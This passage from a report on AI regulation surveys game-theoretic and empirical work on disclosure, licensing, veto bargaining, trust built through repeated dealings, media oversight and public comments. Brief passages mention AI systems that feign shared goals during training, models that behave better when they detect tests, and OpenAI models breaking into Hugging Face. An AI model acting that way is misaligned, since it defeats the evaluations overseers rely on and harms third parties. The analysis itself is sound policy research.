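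These results give a formal argument for broad participation as a source of information, but the advisers need to have different interests and know the facts. Consulting more developers adds little because their interests are similar. Most civil society groups can't test a frontier model before its release, and a group that doesn't know the risk can't tell when a developer is understating it. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research are closer to the second expert in the theoretical model because they have worked with the AI system. Giving critics some access to AI models might therefore help a regulator more than giving them more seats at a hearing.

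### Evidence that can be checked

Officials can also ask for evidence. With *verifiable disclosure*, a company can withhold information but can't fake it. According to *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom started this line of research in 1981. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) mostly discusses a salesman and a buyer, but also mentions a regulated firm and its regulator. It reaches the optimistic conclusion that the informed party discloses everything that matters.

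Suppose developers' risks are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and each developer wants the lowest strictness it can get and has a test result that shows its true risk. If the regulator treats a silent developer as average and sets its strictness at 0.5, every developer with a risk below 0.5 will publish its result. Only developers above 0.5 then stay silent, so the regulator should raise their strictness to 0.75, and those between 0.5 and 0.75 will want to publish too. This continues until only the developer with the highest risk has nothing to gain by publishing, so the regulator can assume that a silent developer has the highest risk.

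Milgrom's proof uses averages instead of these steps. A developer can always reveal everything, so it will withhold information only if this leaves the regulator with an impression at least as favourable as the truth. If withholding ever fooled the regulator, its estimates would be too favourable on average. A regulator that understands the developer's motives would correct for this, so withholding would not fool it.

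The argument depends on a strong assumption, which Milgrom states openly, that the regulator can verify both the test results and the company's claim to have reported everything it knows. A regulator who can't tell whether a company ran thirty tests or fifty doesn't know whether any results were withheld, and so can't infer that the missing ones were unfavorable.

Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only some of the available data. The salesman then reports the most favourable items, and the buyer assumes that every other item is no better than the worst one reported. This seems a sensible way for a small agency to read a long system card. If a company highlights five good results out of twenty, officials should assume the other fifteen are no better than the weakest of those five until the company shows otherwise.

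Competition between interested parties can make up for some of a regulator's weaknesses. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines the conventional view that rivals with checkable evidence will bring out all the relevant facts. A decision-maker who understands the subject and the parties' motives may not need competition, since scepticism toward a single party can be enough. Competition doesn't generally solve the problem for a less capable decision-maker, but it helps if the parties' interests are opposed enough that someone gains from revealing each fact. A naive regulator could therefore do fairly well by hearing from a developer who produces every reassuring result and a critic who produces every alarming one. However, the critic can't reveal alarming results that only the developer has, which is often the situation.

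**When disclosure harms the developer.** Publishing a test result can expose trade secrets or help attackers. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) describes this trade-off between openness and secrecy for AI companies and suggests independent audits as a compromise. In the example above, suppose disclosure harms a developer as much as 0.1 of extra strictness would. Developers with a risk above 0.8 then stay silent, and the regulator sets their strictness at 0.9. If the harm equals 0.25 of extra strictness, the riskier half of developers stays silent.

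*Disclosing to informed traders* (Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith, 2021) finds the same pattern in a more realistic model of managers and investors, where managers disclose only sufficiently good news. A secure, confidential channel to the regulator would reduce what companies lose by disclosing, so more of them should be willing to do it.

Inviting more people to contribute can do harm when disclosure is costly. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* proves that additional informants or better outside information can leave the listener worse off. Silence makes a company with fairly good results look worse than it is, but if the company expects others to correct that impression, it has less reason to bear the cost of disclosing. However, Banerjee and colleagues find that more public information can make managers more likely to disclose. Theory alone is therefore not enough to tell whether published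 reports from a centre like CAISSI would encourage companies to be open or give them an excuse not to be.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information that would cost the firm nothing to release. One explanation is that outsiders can't be sure the manager has any. Suppose half of all developers have tested their models and the regulator can't tell which. A silent developer might be hiding a bad result or might have no result at all. The regulator's best response to silence is then a strictness of about 0.59, and every tested developer with a risk above 0.59 stays silent to blend in with the untested ones. Even if 90 percent of developers have tested, those with a risk above 0.76 can still hide this way.

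This can reward developers for not testing, especially those whose models most need it. A developer that suspects its model's risk is around 0.9 faces a strictness of 0.59 if it never runs the test. If it runs the test and the result is revealed by a whistleblower or under a legal duty to report known dangers, it faces 0.9. A developer with no such suspicion still has reason to test, because it can publish a good result and withhold a bad one.

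The regulator can restore the pressure to disclose without seeing the result, as long as it knows that the test took place. A requirement to test, or to register tests in advance as drug companies do when they give the FDA their trial plans, would give the regulator reason to be suspicious when a developer doesn't report a result. It would not help with models that behave differently under test.

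### Rules that only a safe company would accept

A regulator can also offer terms that attract companies with safe products and deter the rest, so that the companies sort themselves. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, worked out when this is possible. They call the goal a "perfect market outcome", in which all the companies that meet the requirement, and no others, enter the market.

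In this scheme, a company pays an entry fee and picks a licence from a menu. The licence sets how much the company may earn, up to a cap, based on how its model performs in the regulator's tests. Suppose the fee is $10 million, and the licence allows earnings of $100 million if the model passes a test and nothing if it fails. A company whose model has a 5 percent chance of passing expects to earn $5 million and stays away. A company with a 30 percent chance expects $30 million and enters.

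The break-even chance is the fee divided by the cap, here 10 percent. The regulator therefore needs a test that unsafe models pass at most 10 percent of the time and safe ones pass more often. It doesn't need to know any particular company's chances, because the company reveals what it knows by deciding whether to pay.

This assumes that the company knows how its model will perform and cares about expected profit, and that its outcome doesn't depend on what other companies do. It also assumes that the regulator sees only the model's behaviour on a limited sample of tests, which is realistic, but has the power to charge the fee and limit earnings. Singh and colleagues note that a system of penalties could work in the same way.

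Each model would produce a full pattern of test results over the long run. The main result is that a perfect scheme exists if and only if the set of forbidden patterns is closed and convex. Closed means that the set includes its own boundary, and convex means that any mixture of forbidden patterns is also forbidden.

Mixtures matter because a company can create one by switching at random between models. Suppose a rule requires at least 80 percent accuracy for both men and women. One model scores 95 percent for men and 70 percent for women, and another scores 70 percent for men and 95 percent for women, so both fail. But a company that flips a coin to decide which model answers each request will score 82.5 percent for both groups and pass, without improving either model.

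Lists of separate requirements are especially prone to this problem, even if each requirement would be enforceable alone. A company breaks the rules by failing any item, and the combined set of failures usually isn't convex. The regulator can also forbid all mixtures of those failures, but that shuts out some companies that comply. Or it can replace the list with a weighted average, which is enforceable but lets a strong score on one item make up for a weak score on another. That would be a bad choice for a rule about dangerous capabilities, because excellent cybersecurity could then offset help with making a pathogen.

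In one of their experiments, Singh and colleagues also tested image classifiers that had to tell land birds from water birds. In the training photographs, 95 percent of the water birds appeared over water, so a model could do well on such pictures by relying on the background. The licence value of a model trained to rely less on the background grew to the earnings cap of 250 units, while the ordinary model earned less than the 15-unit fee.

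Sorting birds is much simpler than judging a frontier model, which may behave differently when tested and surprise even its developer. Rare disasters are also hard to assess, because a limited sample of tests may not include any. The condition is still useful for checking draft rules. Before adopting a checklist, officials can ask whether a company could pass it by combining systems that each fail.

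### Bargaining inside the industry

Companies within the AI industry also have conflicting interests. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) modelled the developer of a general-purpose AI system and a specialist company that adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. The two companies agree on how to share the revenue, the developer invests in safety, and the specialist can then add to that investment.

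Suppose the revenue equals the safety of the finished product, the two companies split the revenue equally, and each pays half the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds 0.5, so the product's safety is 1 and each company makes a profit of 0.375.

Now suppose the government requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.8, which it already exceeded. The developer can now contribute nothing and leave the specialist to do all the work needed to comply. Safety falls to 0.8, the developer's profit rises to 0.4, and the specialist's drops to 0.08.

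A requirement on both companies does much better. If the developer must reach a safety level of 0.6 and the finished product 1.2, safety rises above its unregulated level and each company earns 0.42. The rule commits both companies to investing more, where each had been investing too little because it paid the full cost of its own effort and received only half of the benefit.

Companies can therefore have honest reasons to support regulation, at least where customers pay for safety, as in this model. Laufer and colleagues also find that regulating the specialist alone often leaves the developer better off. When a frontier developer recommends that officials regulate uses of AI instead of the underlying models, it may be right about the risks, but it could also be favoring the rule that costs it least.

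### Agreement when several parties can say no

Even fully informed people can disagree about how strict a rule should be. A *veto player* is a party that must consent before a rule can change. The political scientist George Tsebelis made the term central to the study of how governments change policy. Suppose that, on the same scale of strictness, the developer's ideal is 0.2, the government's is 0.6 and a civil society group's is 0.9. Each accepts a change only if it brings the rule closer to its own ideal.

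| Current strictness | Developer accepts | Government accepts | Civil society accepts | All three accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | up to 0.3 | up to 1 | up to 1 | up to 0.3 |
| 0.4 | anything lower | up to 0.8 | up to 1 | nothing |
| 1.0 | anything lower | down to 0.2 | down to 0.8 | down to 0.8 |

If the rule starts at 0.4, the developer wants it looser and the other two want it stricter, so nothing changes. The same is true of every starting point from 0.2 to 0.9. If the rule starts at 0.1, all three want it stricter, but the developer will not go past 0.3, which is as far from its ideal as 0.1 is, so the government gets only half of what it wanted.

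Adding another veto player never expands the set of possible changes and often shrinks it. Broad participation can therefore improve a regulator's information while making agreement harder. The regulator can avoid this problem by letting participants give advice without giving them a veto. If the developer could speak but not veto, the government and the civil society group could move the rule from 0.4 to anywhere up to 0.8.

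A company has no formal veto over legislation, though lawmakers who need its cooperation may act as if it did. By contrast, every company that signed the voluntary White House accord could have refused, so the accord could contain only promises that each of them would rather make than not sign.

New information can break a deadlock. Suppose a serious incident convinces everyone that the risk is higher, and all three ideals rise by 0.3. The developer now wants 0.5 and will accept any increase from the current 0.4 up to 0.6. But if the incident convinces only the government and the civil society group, the rule stays at 0.4.

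A second issue can also help, because the parties can trade concessions. Suppose the parties are also negotiating over how much of what companies submit will stay confidential. The developer values a step of confidentiality twice as much as it dislikes a step of strictness. The civil society group dislikes confidentiality as much as it likes strictness, and the government is indifferent to confidentiality. If a package raises strictness by 0.2 and confidentiality by 0.15, the developer loses 0.2 and gains 0.3, the civil society group gains 0.2 and loses 0.15, and the government gains 0.2. All three accept the package, though the developer would have vetoed the stricter rule alone and the civil society group would have vetoed the added confidentiality alone.

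### Why vague principles attract agreement

Negotiators can also agree on wording that leaves open how strict a rule will be. In 1995 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described *incompletely theorised agreements*, in which people agree on something without settling the deeper questions behind it. They may support the same measure for different reasons. For example, a developer who fears that rivals will steal its model and a campaigner who fears that terrorists will steal it can both vote for better security.

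People can also accept a general principle while disagreeing about what it requires. Citizens who all support free speech, for example, still argue about libel. Similarly, a developer and a civil society group might both accept the principle "Test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it." The developer may take it to mean a week of in-house testing, close to 0.2 on the scale, while the civil society group imagines months of independent tests, close to 0.9. If each expects its own reading to win, both prefer the principle to the current rule of 0.4, even though they would never have agreed on a number.

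This kind of agreement can be useful because it gives officials a mandate to start work, and they may learn enough along the way to narrow the disagreement. But someone eventually has to choose a number. If officials choose 0.6, the developer is worse off than under the old rule and will fight the decision in technical consultations, where fewer people are watching. The number of signatures on a declaration is therefore poor evidence of how much the signatories agree.

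The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why some groups are better than others at winning such fights. Suppose a rule would cost five developers $40 million each and save 100 million people $5 each. The public would gain $500 million and the companies would lose $200 million, so the rule is worth having. But a developer should be willing to spend $2 million on lobbyists if that would cut the rule's chance of passing by more than 5 percentage points. For a member of the public, the $5 at stake is worth less than the hour it would take to write a comment.

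The public also has a free-rider problem. Everyone benefits from the rule, including those who did nothing to win it, so each person can reasonably leave the work to others. Five companies have much less trouble with this because they can see who isn't contributing, and one of them may gain enough to pay for the whole campaign alone. Olson argued that large groups usually need to offer something extra, such as insurance or professional services, to get people to join.

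Olson's argument is about money, and it explains less well why people give to environmental groups or campaign against dangers they share with everyone else. Some groups that follow AI policy exist for similar reasons. They still have to find staff who can read a technical consultation and answer it before the deadline, while a frontier developer already employs many such people. A regulator who invites comments but doesn't seek them out will probably hear mostly from companies that want weaker rules, which is the mix of advisers that Krishna and Morgan found least useful. To hear from groups that want stricter rules, officials may have to pay for those groups' expertise.

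## Models of trust built through repeated dealings

Most of the models of advice and disclosure involve a single meeting, so neither side has a record to go by. In practice, customers and governments deal with the same few developers for years. They can remember which developers behaved well, check less often when things go well, and leave when they don't. Researchers have modelled this with evolutionary game theory. Much of this work on AI comes from one group of collaborators around The Anh Han at Teesside University, so agreement among their papers isn't independent confirmation.

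### How a strategy spreads

*Evolutionary game theory* studies how behaviour changes in a population when people copy strategies that have higher payoffs. Each player follows a simple strategy, such as "always use the product". Players meet at random, receive payoffs and occasionally compare their own payoff with that of someone in the same role. A player is more likely to copy the other's strategy if the other's payoff is higher. Strategies with above-average payoffs therefore spread without anyone having to work out the best one in advance. A state is stable if the population returns to it after a few players try something else. Copying can be noisy, and in many of the simulations a player who meets someone with a payoff 2 units higher copies them only about 55 percent of the time.

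### Why regulators cut corners

In *Trust AI Regulation?*, Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024) model populations of users, developers and regulators. Each encounter involves one member of each population. The user either trusts the AI system and so uses it, or avoids it. The developer follows safety rules or ignores them, and the regulator enforces the rules or skimps on enforcement.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
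|---|---|---|
| x | Share of users who trust | 0.8 |
| y | Share of developers who comply | 0.5 |
| z | Share of regulators who enforce | 0.6 |
| b_U | User's benefit from safe AI | 4 |
| ε | Fraction of that benefit the user gets from unsafe AI (negative if it does harm) | 0.2 or −0.1 |
| b_P | Developer's income when a user adopts its system | 4 |
| c_P | Developer's cost of complying | 0.5 |
| u | Punishment for a developer caught violating the rules | 1.5 |
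| b_R | Regulator's income when a user adopts the system | 4 |
| c_R | Regulator's cost of enforcing | 0.5 |
| v | Regulator's extra cost of punishing a violator | 0.5 |

Complying spares a developer the punishment u only when it meets both a trusting user and an enforcing regulator, which happens with probability xz, so the expected gain from complying is uxz − c_P. The developer's income b_P does not affect this gain, because a trusting user buys the product either way. Developers therefore comply only if uxz is greater than c_P.

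Compared with cutting corners, enforcing the rules changes a regulator's payoff by −c_R − x(1 − y)v. The regulator always loses c_R by enforcing, and it also loses v whenever a trusting user meets a violating developer. It receives b_R whether it enforces or not, so b_R drops out of the comparison. Both remaining terms are negative, so cutting corners always gives the regulator a higher payoff. Punishing developers more heavily wouldn't help, because the punishment, u, doesn't affect the regulator's payoff.

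With the values in the table, a developer gains 1.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.22 by complying, so complying is the better choice for now. But a regulator loses 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7 by enforcing, so regulators start to copy those who don't enforce. If x stays at 0.8, developers stop complying once fewer than about 42 percent of regulators enforce.

Users' choices then depend on ε, because a user who trusts gains b_U(y + ε(1 − y)), where y is the share of developers who comply. If ε is 0.2, each user gains 0.8 even when no developer complies, so everyone keeps using unsafe AI. If ε is −0.1, users stop using AI once fewer than about 9 percent of developers comply.

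This bleak view of regulators fits some better than others. Alalawi and colleagues were thinking partly of governments that delegate enforcement to private audit firms, which want to make a profit, but a civil servant may enforce a rule out of duty.

### Rewarding regulators for catching violations

One remedy is for the government to pay a regulator a reward, b_fo, each time it catches a violator whose system people are using. The regulator's gain from enforcing becomes −c_R + x(1 − y)(b_fo − v). This can be positive only if the reward exceeds c_R + v, which is 1 in the example.

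Suppose the reward is 2 and every user trusts. Regulators then benefit from enforcing the rules only while more than a third of developers are violating them. Below that share, regulators find too few violations to cover their costs, so they enforce less. More developers then break the rules because violations go unpunished, and enforcement becomes worthwhile again. Alalawi and colleagues found such cycles in their simulations.

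In this example, an average of one third of developers are unsafe and one third of regulators enforce over a full cycle. If the government doubled the punishment for developers, the share of regulators who enforce would fall to a sixth, while the share of unsafe developers would stay at a third. Less enforcement would be enough to deter developers, so regulators would do less of it. Raising the reward from 2 to 3.5 would halve the share of unsafe developers.

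The reward also depends on people using AI. In the simulations with finite populations, trust developed only if unsafe AI still gave users some benefit. If it harmed them, they avoided AI, so there were no violations for which regulators could be rewarded.

### Users who look at the regulator's record

The other remedy is *conditional trust*, in which users adopt an AI system only if its regulator has a good record. A regulator that cuts corners then loses b_R, because users stay away from the systems it oversees. Its gain from enforcing becomes b_R x − c_R + x(1 − y)(b_fo − v). In the example, with no reward, this is 3.2 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 2.5, up from −0.7.

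Conditional trust still works when there are no violations left to catch. If every developer complies, the regulator's gain is b_R x − c_R, so it keeps enforcing as long as more than an eighth of users base their trust on its record. Full trust, compliance and enforcement can therefore last if b_R exceeds c_R and u exceeds c_P. But enough users must consider the record from the start, because the regulator gains nothing from a good reputation if users ignore it.

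The remedy fails if regulation costs too much. With c_R at 5, a regulator loses 1 by enforcing even if every user checks its record and every developer complies. Alalawi and colleagues consider high costs plausible for frontier AI, so they recommend that governments build up their own testing capacity. If governments don't, conditional trust can leave users worse off by keeping them away from a product that would have done them some good.

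The model also depends on the regulator's record being public and accurate, but outsiders have little evidence for judging a testing centre like CAISSI when it pauses its reports. And the model requires that a regulator lose income when users stop trusting it. This might be true of a private auditor whose certificate nobody wants any more, but legislatures fund public agencies like the EU AI Office and don't automatically cut their budgets when people use less AI. If the developer chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor may worry more about keeping that client than about its reputation with users.

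### Trust as checking less often

Alalawi and colleagues' model treats trusting an AI system and using it as the same thing, but someone can use a product while checking it constantly, which most people wouldn't call trust. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines trust as checking the other party less often. Checking takes time and money, so people save some of both by trusting a reliable partner. In an experiment the paper cites, people checked what their partner had done less when they had to pay to see it, especially in later rounds.

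Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, apply this definition to users and developers who meet for r rounds. Each developer is either always safe or always unsafe. It earns b_c in every round in which a user adopts its product. Safety costs it c a round, and an unsafe developer instead pays a penalty v for every round of use. (In Alalawi and colleagues' model, v was the regulator's cost of punishing.) Users choose among five strategies:

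- Always use the product and never check.
- Never use it.
- Check every round and stop using the product after a violation.
- Do the same, but check only occasionally after several safe rounds.
- Check every round, but after several violations stay away and look only occasionally to see whether the developer has improved.

Suppose b_c = 4, c = 1, v = 0.5 and r = 10. If users never check, a developer earns 4 − 1 = 3 a round when it is safe and 4 − 0.5 = 3.5 when it is unsafe. Full trust therefore encourages unsafe behaviour, because the penalty (v) is smaller than the cost of safety (c). If users check every round and stop after a violation, a safe developer still earns 3 a round, but an unsafe one earns 3.5 once and then loses the customer, so it averages 0.35 a round over the ten rounds.

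If about 16 percent of users check on developers and leave after a violation, a safe developer earns more than an unsafe one, and these users protect the other 84 percent. But users get this protection even if they don't check, so careful users have a reason to stop checking. If too many stop, unsafe development becomes more profitable again.

Users can ease this problem by checking less often once a developer has a good record. Suppose each check lowers the user's payoff by 0.5. Checking a safe developer in all ten rounds lowers it by 5. If the user instead checks the first three rounds and then an average of one round in four, they make 4.75 checks on average, which lower the payoff by about 2.4.

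This saving also helps careful users survive in a fairly safe market, so some trust can keep more people vigilant than constant suspicion would. Suppose each check lowers a user's payoff by 0.1 and each round with an unsafe product lowers it by 0.8. A user who checks every round does better than one who never checks only if more than 14 percent of developers are unsafe. For a user who relaxes after three safe rounds, the threshold is 7 percent.

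### Where the dealings end up

Bashir and colleagues find three simple outcomes that can last in very large populations.

| Long-run outcome | When it is stable |
|---|---|
| Users stay away and developers are unsafe | Unsafe AI harms its users |
| Users adopt AI without checking and developers are unsafe | Unsafe AI still benefits its users, and the penalty is below the cost of safety |
| Users adopt AI without checking and developers are safe | The penalty is above the cost of safety |

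In the example, the penalty of 0.5 is too low for the safe outcome to last. If the government raised it to 1.5, an unsafe developer would earn at most 2.5 a round, less than a safe one, even if nobody checked. But if unsafe AI harms users, the first outcome also remains stable. An industry that starts with a bad enough reputation can therefore stay in that outcome under the same law that keeps another industry safe.

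These conditions don't include how much checking reduces a user's payoff, but that amount affects which outcome the population reaches and how quickly. In one set of simulations, safety reduced developers' payoff by 0.5 and the penalty was only 0.1. When checking reduced users' payoff only slightly, developers still became safe because users avoided the unsafe ones. When the reduction was 0.5, safety rose and fell in cycles. When it was 1, a quarter of what a safe product was worth to the user, most users adopted without checking, developers took advantage of them, and users eventually left.

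Bashir and colleagues also simulated players who learned by trial and error instead of copying others. At higher checking costs, developers stayed safe more often than they did when players copied each other, because the players kept experimenting and so some were always checking. When players tried a random strategy 10 percent of the time instead of 1 percent, 56 percent of developers stayed safe even at a checking cost of 2.

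These results support policies that make checking easier, such as standard documentation, independent evaluations and audits that users can read. They also support large penalties, but the model understates how hard these are to achieve because it assumes an unsafe developer pays v in every round of use, as if the regulator always caught it. If a regulator catches only one violation in ten, each fine must exceed 10 for the average penalty per violation to exceed a safety cost of 1. A government that doesn't know what happens inside a company will need much larger fines or more inspectors.

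### Developers who build trust to exploit it

In Bashir and colleagues' model, each developer is either always safe or always unsafe, so none can behave well at first and then start cutting corners once users relax. Perret and colleagues include a strategy of this kind in their model, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate.

In the ten-round example, whether such a betrayal earns the developer more than staying safe depends on how often the user checks. Suppose the developer is safe for three rounds and unsafe after that. If the user then checks one round in four, the developer plays about 3.5 unsafe rounds before it loses the customer. It averages 2.1 a round, less than the 3 it would earn by staying safe. If the user checks only one round in 25, the developer averages about 3.1, slightly more than it would earn by staying safe. The break-even point is about one check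 in 20 rounds.

Perret and colleagues found that players who check occasionally can remain common even when exploiters are present. They also compared checking 25 percent and 4 percent of the time after a partner has earned trust. The lower rate increased cooperation in games with a weak temptation to cheat but reduced it in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better in any single round by cheating, whatever the other does. A developer's situation is closer to the prisoner's dilemma when it can save money on safety without anyone noticing.

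Checking only occasionally also helps when people make mistakes. If two players each copy the other's last move, one accidental betrayal sets off a long series of retaliations. A player who wasn't checking in that round doesn't notice the betrayal and keeps cooperating. In the prisoner's dilemma, trust helped most when players made mistakes 2 to 3 percent of the time. This is an argument against regulators treating every small reporting error as bad faith.

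Perret and colleagues compare their exploiters to AI systems that seem to share human goals during training but pursue other goals once people stop watching closely. An auditor may have to deal with a developer and a model that both behave better under inspection.

### Journalists as checkers

Few users can test an AI system themselves, but a journalist can investigate once and inform thousands of readers. Press coverage has sometimes changed company behaviour. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes et al., 2025) gives the example of a Vox investigation into contracts that stopped departing OpenAI employees from criticising the company. OpenAI removed the clauses after the story appeared.

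The model has no government. Users can choose to always adopt AI, never adopt it, or follow a news outlet, which is either a good one they pay for or a free one that guesses at random. Suppose each sale earns a developer 0.4, safety costs it 0.1, and every user follows an outlet that is right 90 percent of the time. A safe developer earns 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.26, and an unsafe one earns 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. If the outlet is right only 60 percent of the time, the safe developer earns 0.14 and the unsafe one 0.16, so safety is no longer the more profitable choice.

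Success can also undermine good reporting. Once most developers are safe, readers stop paying for investigations and adopt everything. Unsafe developers then take advantage of them until good reporting becomes valuable again. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues tried nearly 1.2 million starting mixtures of strategies, and 38.6 percent ended with every developer unsafe and no users. Small differences in the starting mixture could decide the result. In one case, the market kept cycling if half the developers started out safe but collapsed if only 45 percent did. Simulated populations could recover from such a collapse if some players tried new strategies at random.

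Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, add regulators and treat journalists as self-interested too. A journalist can investigate, at a cost, or publish a guess. Investigating is worthwhile if the cost is less than the product of three quantities: the share of users who follow the journalist, the chance that a guess would be wrong, and the reputation at stake. If everyone follows the journalist and guesses are wrong half the time, investigating is worthwhile only if the reputation at stake is worth more than twice the cost.

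Balabanova and colleagues also compare journalism about developers with journalism about regulators. When journalists report accurately on developers, users can avoid unsafe products directly, and developers become safe without much help from regulators. Regulators then stop making an effort, which leaves little protection if the journalism later gets worse. Reporting on regulators gives users the information they need for conditional trust and gives regulators a reason to keep working.

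For frontier AI, reporting on regulators may also be more practical than reporting on developers. A journalist can find out how many inspectors an agency has and whether it publishes its findings, but would probably need a leak to learn how a company tested an internal model. It is also unclear how much bad publicity changes what developers do. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of related research, lists the effect of public scandals on developers' incentives as an open question.

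### Language models in the roles

In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Mistral Large from the French company Mistral, play these games as users, developers and regulators, with payoffs from Alalawi and colleagues' model. The two language models reacted to conditional trust in opposite ways in single-round games. GPT-4o's users became more trusting, and its developers and regulators mostly behaved well. With Mistral Large, users refused to trust, and developers and regulators cut corners.

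Over ten rounds, the developers and regulators played by GPT-4o started out cooperative and became less so, while Mistral Large's cooperation dipped and then recovered. When the players had assigned personalities, such as a strict regulator or a risk-taking user, both models mostly ended up with distrustful users, unsafe developers and lax regulators.

Both models faced the same payoffs, so their disagreement probably comes from how the companies trained them. The results are therefore weak evidence about how people would respond to conditional trust. They matter more to anyone planning to use such models to help run a regulator.

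*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with data from 341 people. In its game, companies race to win a prize, and each can move faster by being unsafe, but then risks losing everything if it wins. People chose the unsafe option 56 percent of the time in the first five rounds. The rate was 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 83 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

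GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, at 54 percent, but played differently from people. The best predictor of people's choices was their opponent's previous move, while nothing predicted GPT-5.4-nano's choices well. Each model also tended to use a narrower range of strategies than people did. Pham and colleagues tested whether one small, older model, Qwen2.5-7B, could follow the game. It answered 97 percent of questions about the rules correctly but updated the state of the game correctly only 22 percent of the time. A model in a simulation can therefore make choices that look sensible even when it doesn't correctly track the state of the game.

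The human data support one assumption behind the trust models, that people respond to how others have treated them. But the participants were playing a short game, so their behavior may not match that of a company with shareholders and a safety team.

### Lasting harm, few companies and false signals

In these models, users can recover from a bad experience and learn from it. In the example, a user loses 0.8 in an unsafe round and gains 4 in a safe one, so one safe round more than makes up for the loss. If the loss were 400, it would take a hundred safe rounds to offset it, and refusing to deal with the developer afterwards would come too late. Overlooking an occasional mistake would also be a bad policy. For harm that nobody can undo, such as the release of a pathogen, regulators need to check the developer before the first violation, however good its record is.

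The models also assume large populations, often of 100 or more players in each role. There are only a few frontier developers, and they don't pick strategies by copying a random competitor. They can plan years ahead, negotiate with one another and notice that their own choices change the market. The EU has one AI Office, so there is no population of regulators in which good enforcement could spread. Threats to leave are also weaker than in the models, because a hospital that has built its records system around one company's model can't easily switch after a violation, and a government may need the company's help with national security.

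Developers might also have a reason to betray trust near the end of a relationship. In the ten-round example, a developer that knows which round is the last can earn slightly more by being safe in the first nine rounds and unsafe in the tenth than by always being safe. Similarly, a company that expects its next model to make it far richer than its competitors may care little what customers will think of it later.

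Most of the models assume that checks are accurate. But a check might catch unsafe behaviour only one time in ten, because the AI system behaves better when it detects a test. A user who checks one round in four would then catch violations about as often as a user with perfect checks who checks one round in 40. In the example, that is too rare to deter betrayal. Companies can also spend money on looking safe, and false alarms can drive customers away from careful developers. Publishing more safety information makes checking easier, but it builds deserved trust only if the information is accurate.

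Finally, the users in these models care only about what happens to them. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out wider harms, such as biased decisions about minority groups. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* argues that many of the most severe risks of advanced AI may fall first on developers and their immediate users, which would give both a reason to be careful. But when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the victim was another company.

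In Bashir and colleagues' model, users have no reason to pay for checks if an unsafe product benefits them and harms other people. Some may even prefer the unsafe product, as a criminal would prefer an AI model with weak safeguards. Only the penalty can then make developers act safely, so the people at risk have to rely on a government that can find violations and is willing to punish them.

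## Studies of hearings, public comments and company proposals

Formal models of advice and trust rest on assumptions about what each party wants and knows. Researchers can check some of those assumptions against the many public comments, transcripts and policy papers that companies, campaigners and officials produce. They can count who speaks, what they cite and what they ask for, but they can seldom tell from a text what changed an official's mind.

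### Who brings evidence to regulators

A US federal agency planning a rule usually publishes a proposal, invites anyone to comment, and has to consider the comments before issuing the final version. Agencies also ask for information before they have a proposal. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) uses these comments to look for *information capture*, in which companies gain control over a decision through the volume and complexity of the technical material they supply.

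Tran and colleagues collected 40 dockets (public files on a proposed rule or a request for information) from ten agencies. Each docket was strongly related to AI and had led to a government response, such as a report or guidance. The agencies had received 13,698 comments, and Tran and colleagues kept 2,664 of them, about 19 percent. They dropped near-identical letters from mass campaigns. They also dropped comments shorter than two pages, because earlier research had found that short comments rarely contain much substance. Individuals wrote about 80 percent of these short comments.

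This choice makes sense in a study of citations, but it excludes most of what ordinary people wrote. An animator and a small-business owner sent nearly identical letters objecting that companies had trained AI on their work without consent or payment. People can know a lot about how AI has affected their income without citing any sources.

Tran and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to find the citations and compared its output with 101 comments they had annotated by hand. The model found between 80 and 90 percent of the citations, and about 80 percent of what it returned was correct. The full set contained 26,540 citations, of which 54 percent were to websites, 20 percent to research articles, 19 percent to government documents and 6 percent to legal sources.

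Longer comments cite more, so Tran and colleagues estimated how many citations each group would include in a comment of the same, typical length.

| Commenter | Citations in a comment of typical length | Research articles cited, compared with businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 9.6 | about 8 times as many |
| Civil society groups | 9.3 | about 3 times as many |
| Government bodies | 8.6 | about 6 times as many |
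| Trade associations and coalitions | 6.7 | about the same |
| Businesses | 4.0 | – |
| Individuals | 2.5 | about 0.6 times as many |

The differences in total citations among the top four groups are small enough to be due to chance, but the gap between those groups and businesses is too large for that.

Tran and colleagues also expected businesses to cite their own work more than others do, as food companies had done in an earlier study of public health consultations. They found no reliable difference between the groups. More than half of all the commenters they examined cited themselves at least once, and just 38 organisations produced 55 percent of the self-citations. Thirteen of those were civil society groups, ten were businesses, nine were universities and six were trade associations. When businesses cited their own research, 64 percent of it had not yet been through peer review, compared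 with 38 percent for universities. (In their discussion, Tran and colleagues say that businesses refer to their own research most often, but their figures show that universities do.)

They conclude that public comments alone don't look like a means of information capture. They also sort the commenters into roles defined by the political scientist Roger Pielke, with civil society groups as "honest brokers", who widen officials' range of options, and businesses as "issue advocates", who narrow it.

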